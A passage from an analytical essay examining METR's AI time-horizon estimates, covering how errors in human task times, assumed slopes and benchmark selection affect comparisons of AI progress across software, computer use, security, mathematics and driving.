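Kwa makes the same argument about errors that grow with task length, noting that METR's original tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. If the longest tasks are overestimated threefold compared with the shortest, the range, measured in doublings, grows by 1.6, or 12%. On a benchmark whose true range is only fivefold, like METR's assumed times for LiveCodeBench, the same error would increase the range by 68%. The stability of METR's doubling time is therefore not evidence that a trend from a narrow benchmark is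 equally stable.

A doubling time also assumes exponential growth. One Bayesian reanalysis of METR's revised suite, covering models up to GPT-5.2, compared four growth curves: an exponential, two that accelerate and one that eventually levels off. All four fitted the results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A METR researcher objected that data going back to 2019 would probably favour some curves over others, but the four still fitted nearly equally well after the older models were added.

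METR defends the exponential on its results page, saying that it fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that there has been no sign of growth slowing down. Since then, METR's doubling time has shortened from about seven months to 3.6 months. This counts against levelling off but doesn't show whether growth is accelerating steadily or has moved to a faster exponential.

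## What the assumptions do to comparisons between domains

In July 2025, METR compared AI progress across nine benchmarks from several fields. In contest mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. In computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved more slowly, with one doubling every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

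These figures are rough, and METR doesn't state them consistently. It gives the computer-use gap as 40 to 100 times in the summary, about 50 times in the results and about 100 times in the conclusion. The figures also describe models from early 2025. There seems to be no later recalculation, and METR's running results page still refers readers to the 2025 comparison. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa repeated the 40- to 100-fold gap and added that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Its software horizon was about two hours.

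### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

One can compare two fields by the length of their horizons (the level) or by how fast those horizons grow (the trend). Most errors distort one comparison more than the other.

| Error | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All human times are wrong by the same factor | Wrong by that factor | None |
| Human times are too spread out or too squeezed, and the slope is fitted | Grows with distance from the tasks whose times are right | Too short or too long in proportion |
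| The same error, but the slope is assumed | Shifts with the typical task's time | Small on a benchmark with a narrow range |
| The assumed slope is wrong | Small near a 50% score, large far from it | Too short or too long in proportion |
| The horizon is beyond the longest task | Depends on the choice of curve | Can go either way |

An example shows the difference between a fitted and an assumed slope. Suppose a benchmark's tasks take people 5 to 25 minutes, but a researcher lists them at 5 to 125 minutes. Measured in doublings, the listed range is twice as wide as the true range. Suppose also that the best overall score rises from 30% to 70% over one year.

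With the correct times and an assumed slope of 0.6 per doubling, the horizon grows from 4 to 31 minutes. With the wrong times, it grows from 8 to 77 minutes. The wrong times make the horizon more than twice as long but hardly change the doubling time (3.7 months instead of 4.1). If the researcher instead fits the slope to the results for each task, the horizon grows from 3 minutes to more than 3 hours, and the doubling time drops to two months.

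Fitting the slope is normally the better method, but any error in the spread of the human times carries directly into the trend. This matters for Mock AIME, where METR fitted the slope and the adjustment for failure widened the range of times from fivefold to 50-fold. Assuming a slope gives some protection against such errors, but only if the range is narrow. When a suite's range is as wide as that of METR's own, the overall score depends mostly on where in the range the horizon falls, so stretching the range also stretches the trend.

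Several of METR's figures rely on extrapolation. The longest LiveCodeBench problem takes 80 minutes under METR's assumptions, so any competitive programming horizon in the upper part of the 50- to 200-minute range is longer than every problem in the benchmark.

### Whose time METR used

A one-hour horizon means an hour of human work, but METR's benchmarks differ in whose work they measure and how they treat human failures.

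| Benchmark | Source of the human time | Failures counted? | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Mostly paid professionals new to the task | No | Fitted |
| Mock AIME | Kwa's estimate for a student scoring about 10 out of 15 | Yes, for each question | Fitted |
| MATH | Kwa's own timed attempts | Yes, for each level | Assumed |
| LiveCodeBench | Kwa's typical times from interview practice | No | Fitted |
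| GPQA Diamond | Two experts' annotations | No | Fitted |
| OSWorld | Students new to the tasks and the software | Yes, one factor for all tasks | Assumed |
| Tesla | Distance at assumed speeds | Not applicable | Not needed |

METR acknowledges that leaving human failures out of the software times may make software horizons too short relative to other fields. Counting them would lengthen software horizons by less than half, a small correction compared with the differences in skill between the people chosen as the reference for each field. A top-250 contestant, an engineer with five years' experience and a student with basic office skills are all reasonable choices in their own fields, but it's hard to say what equal skill would mean across those fields.

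People's tools differ too. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used language models' predictions, points out that the people METR timed on the RE-Bench research problems could use language models, whereas its own imaginary researcher works without AI. If AI help halves the time a person needs, it also halves every AI model's measured horizon, even though the models haven't changed.

### Computer use and software

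The 40- to 100-fold gap between computer use and the leading fields is the firmest comparison in METR's study, because the scores behind it were close to 50%. Epoch AI reported that the best OSWorld score in spring 2025 was 42.5%, on tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. METR's correction for human failures raises the 112 seconds to 2.6 minutes. The table uses that time for every task and compares the 2025 score with one from August 2026.

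| Overall score on OSWorld | β = 0.3 per doubling | β = 0.6 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% (spring 2025) | 1.3 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 86.0% (August 2026) | 2.9 hours | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |

For 2025, varying the assumed slope over a fourfold range changed the estimated horizon by less than a factor of two. Across that range, the estimate differed from a software horizon of 100 minutes by a factor of 46 to 78.

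The task durations would have to be very wrong to produce a gap of that size. OSWorld's two-minute tasks would have to take about an hour and a half, but the people who did them worked under timed conditions. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers similar work on five operating systems, reports an average human time of 201 seconds, which is longer than OSWorld's median but still only a few minutes.

The software times could be too long instead. Contractors working on METR's own code took up to 18 times as long as its maintainers, but dividing the software horizon of 100 minutes by 18 still leaves 5.6 minutes, three times the computer-use horizon. A similar correction would shorten the computer-use horizon too, since people who knew the OSWorld software well would have been faster than the students.

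METR's finding that computer use improved at a similar rate is less certain. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of the benchmark. The rise from 42.5% to 86.0% took about 15 months, which means the horizon doubled every 2.1, 4.2 or 8.5 months, depending on the assumed slope. The slope therefore almost entirely determines the trend since 2025, although it hardly affects the gap in that year.

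*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a newer benchmark, allows a rough check of the slope. Its 108 computer tasks have a median human time of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Its log-odds of success are 2.97 lower on OSWorld 2.0, where the typical task is 37 times as long, or 5.2 doublings. The slope is therefore about 0.57 per doubling, very close to METR's assumption. The model's 50% horizon is about 19 minutes, which falls between the typical task lengths of the two benchmarks, so the estimate doesn't depend on extrapolation.

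However, the two benchmarks differ in more than task length. An agent completes an OSWorld 2.0 task only if it passes every checkpoint, and tasks average 27 checkpoints. Annotators also estimated the human times, giving broad ranges such as two to five hours.

The results within OSWorld 2.0 support the same conclusion but are too few to confirm it. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, and none above 163 minutes. Assuming plausible typical times for the five length groups, a logistic fit again gives a slope of about 0.6, but the 15 successes behind it are compatible with slopes from about 0.1 to 1.1.

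If 19 minutes is roughly right, the gap had not closed by mid-2026, since METR's software horizon for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, or 38 times as long. The delay looks similar too, since METR's software horizon first reached about 20 minutes with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some 20 months before the OSWorld 2.0 results.

Scores have risen since. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but with modified tasks and grading, so the result isn't directly comparable. Taken at face value, it gives a horizon of about 65 minutes, and the estimate ranges only from 44 to 79 minutes across a fourfold range of slopes. As in 2025, a score near 50% on long tasks is far more informative about the horizon than a score of 86% on short ones.

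When a model can write a script instead of clicking through menus, a computer-use benchmark partly measures software ability, so the two domains aren't clearly separate. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files and programming interfaces in 77 of the 108 tasks. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI models have become better at reading a screen.

### Security and software

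The tenfold gap that Peters found in 2025 between security and software is much weaker evidence of a real difference. Part of the gap probably comes from the use of first-solve times, which are the times of the fastest of many skilled teams. Later figures also make it possible to compare the domains for the same AI model.

| AI model | Security horizon | METR's software horizon | Longer horizon |
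|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of mid-2025 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | Software, 10 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | Software, 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours | 5.8 hours | Software, 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours | 5.8 hours | Security, 1.8 times |

(The token limits apply to the security tests only.)

By Lyptus Research's and AISI's estimates, software horizons were growing somewhat faster than security horizons, so faster progress in security can't explain why the gap shrank. Most of the change must come from differences in the human times, the tasks and the limits on the models.

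The last row may be the fairest of the four. METR says it gave models enough computing power on its tasks for their performance to level off, while GPT-5.3 Codex was clearly still improving at two million tokens in the security tests. The larger figure is somewhat too high, but a modest correction would leave the two horizons about equal. Elite solvers could therefore explain part of the original gap, and tight token budgets could explain part of the gap that remained in 2026. It is unclear whether AI models are really worse at security than at software.

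### Mathematics and coding

Within METR's leading group, one field's horizon may be two or three times another's. Differences of this size are too small to interpret.

According to Kwa's note, METR's error bars for a single software horizon have historically covered about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a mathematics horizon and a software horizon are each uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of 2.7.

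Comparing two AI models on the same tasks is safer than comparing domains, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both models' horizons. Kwa notes that the error bars for comparisons between models are a bit smaller. Two domains have no tasks in common, so an unusually hard set in one lowers only that domain's horizon.

Even within software, METR's revisions have moved horizons noticeably. In January 2026, METR reported that changing its task suite had moved individual models' horizons by up to 57% and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. In March, it reported that correcting the penalty on steep slopes had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Horizons moved this much even though METR had measured times for most of its tasks and full results for all of them.

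The human times for mathematics are much less certain. On Mock AIME, the choice of reference contestant alone can change the last question's adjusted time fivefold, so the difference between a horizon of 80 minutes on one benchmark and 200 on another means little.

The doubling times in this group are no easier to rank. They range from two to six months, but errors of a factor of 1.7 in either direction would produce that range even if every field were really doubling every three and a half months. The known errors are at least that large. Using a fitted slope instead of an assumed one changes the doubling time on LiveCodeBench by a factor of about two, and adjusting for human failures has a similar effect on Mock AIME.

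The slow trend in driving is harder to attribute to the assumptions, because it depends on neither an assumed slope nor the assumed speeds. The remaining possible explanation is that drivers used better versions on harder roads. If the true doubling time were six months, the system would have improved 16-fold in two years instead of the measured 2.3-fold, so drivers' choices would have had to hide a sevenfold improvement. In the earlier example, a switch from mostly easy roads to an equal mix reduced the distance between disengagements by a factor of about three. Such changes could hide part of the improvement but probably not all of it. Tesla's system most likely did improve more slowly than AI models did at mathematics or coding, but this may not be true of every self-driving car.

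### Which tasks become benchmarks

Even a perfect comparison of benchmarks could mislead about the fields they cover, because benchmark tasks are not a random sample of the work in those fields. METR expects every benchmark to be easier for AI than real work in the same field. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and an AI company can train a model on any task that a computer can score automatically. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from its comparison.

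The timing of benchmarks introduces another bias. METR suggests that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months, which would overrepresent fast-moving fields in the comparison. According to Kwa's note, most developers, METR included, choose individual tasks in the same way, writing ones that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Scores in a field measured this way start low and then rise quickly, even if AI had long been good at the field's easier tasks and remains poor at its harder ones.

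Benchmarks that turn out too easy may never be published. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes an attempt to build a benchmark from 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Three leading models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The company looked for ways to make the tasks harder, found none that were fair and still separated the top models, and published its findings instead of a benchmark. Anyone who compares fields using existing benchmarks will miss results like this one and underestimate AI's ability to use computers. Leaving out work that is too hard to score can have the opposite effect, making AI look more capable than it is.

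METR says it doesn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real work is. It also doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor, which would not change the trends, or a difference in growth rate.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is large and growing. He compares benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

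Those ratios are as large as the gap between software and computer use, but they combine several differences. The benchmark horizon is itself inferred from Epoch's capability index, and at 80% success such conversions depend heavily on the slope. The growth figures cover four months at one company. Employees may also give AI models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length, much as with Tesla's drivers. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark horizon applies to a company's daily work, but it is weak evidence about how fast the two are diverging.

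### When many noisy estimates agree

METR accepts that any one of its results is noisy but argues that the benchmarks "in aggregate" point towards a similar trend. This is a good argument if the errors are independent. If nine estimates are each uncertain by a factor of three, their average is then uncertain by a factor of only about 1.4, because estimates that are too high tend to offset those that are too low.

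Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the estimates share. If all nine estimates also share an error of a factor of two, their average is uncertain by a factor of 2.2, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind will never bring that uncertainty below a factor of two.

Several of METR's estimates rest on the same assumptions. The human times for MATH, LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME, three of the five benchmarks in the leading group, depend on Kwa's own speed or judgement. If he is faster than the people METR timed on software, the MATH and LiveCodeBench horizons are both too short to compare fairly with the software horizons. OSWorld, WebArena and MATH use the same assumed slope. If that slope were wrong in the same direction for all three, their doubling times would agree with each other but all be wrong.

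The exponential shape also comes partly from the assumptions. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve over time, so their log-odds rise steadily. The overall-score method divides the log-odds by a constant and treats the result as the number of doublings of the time horizon, which always turns a steady rise into exponential growth. Finding exponential growth in many fields is therefore less surprising than it looks, as is BRIDGE's agreement with METR's trend.

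These objections weaken METR's defence less than they might seem to. The shared slope can't explain the trends on LiveCodeBench, Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond, where METR fitted the slope to the data, or on METR's own tasks, which mostly have measured times. One person's speed affects the level of the time horizon much more than its trend. Since 2025, AISI and Lyptus Research have found doubling times of four to six months in security, using their own tasks and experts. If the true doubling times were years, it would take several unrelated mistakes for all these estimates to come out in months.

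But all those estimates come from scorable tasks that AI models do on a computer. Driving is the only field in METR's comparison with data from ordinary use instead of a benchmark, the only one for which METR used an entirely different method, and the only one with a clearly different trend. Progress may simply be slower in driving, but one example can't show whether other kinds of physical or everyday work would look more like driving or more like coding.

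Even if every horizon were exact, human time might not be an even scale of capability, so equal horizons in two fields need not mean equal ability, and equal growth need not mean equal progress. A horizon can become enormous in a field where extra time helps people little. Chess is an extreme case. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which the chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days and modern ones have horizons of decades, though the calculation depends on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time.

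The scale also looks uneven within software. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about seven hours longer than Claude Opus 4.5's, so measured in hours, that update was a bigger advance than everything from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Counting doublings gives a more plausible comparison, with the update making up 1.3 of the more than 14 doublings since GPT-2. But doublings aren't all equal either, because METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

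That flat stretch affects how to read the computer-use gap. The gap, from 2 to 100 minutes, is 5.6 doublings, and 3.9 of them fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If computer tasks had the same flat stretch, most of the gap would reflect a small difference in ability, and a slightly better model could close much of it at once. Scores on the two OSWorld benchmarks suggest that computer tasks have no such stretch, because Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell at close to METR's usual slope between tasks of about 3 minutes and tasks of 1.6 hours. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes may therefore take a much larger improvement in computer use than in software.
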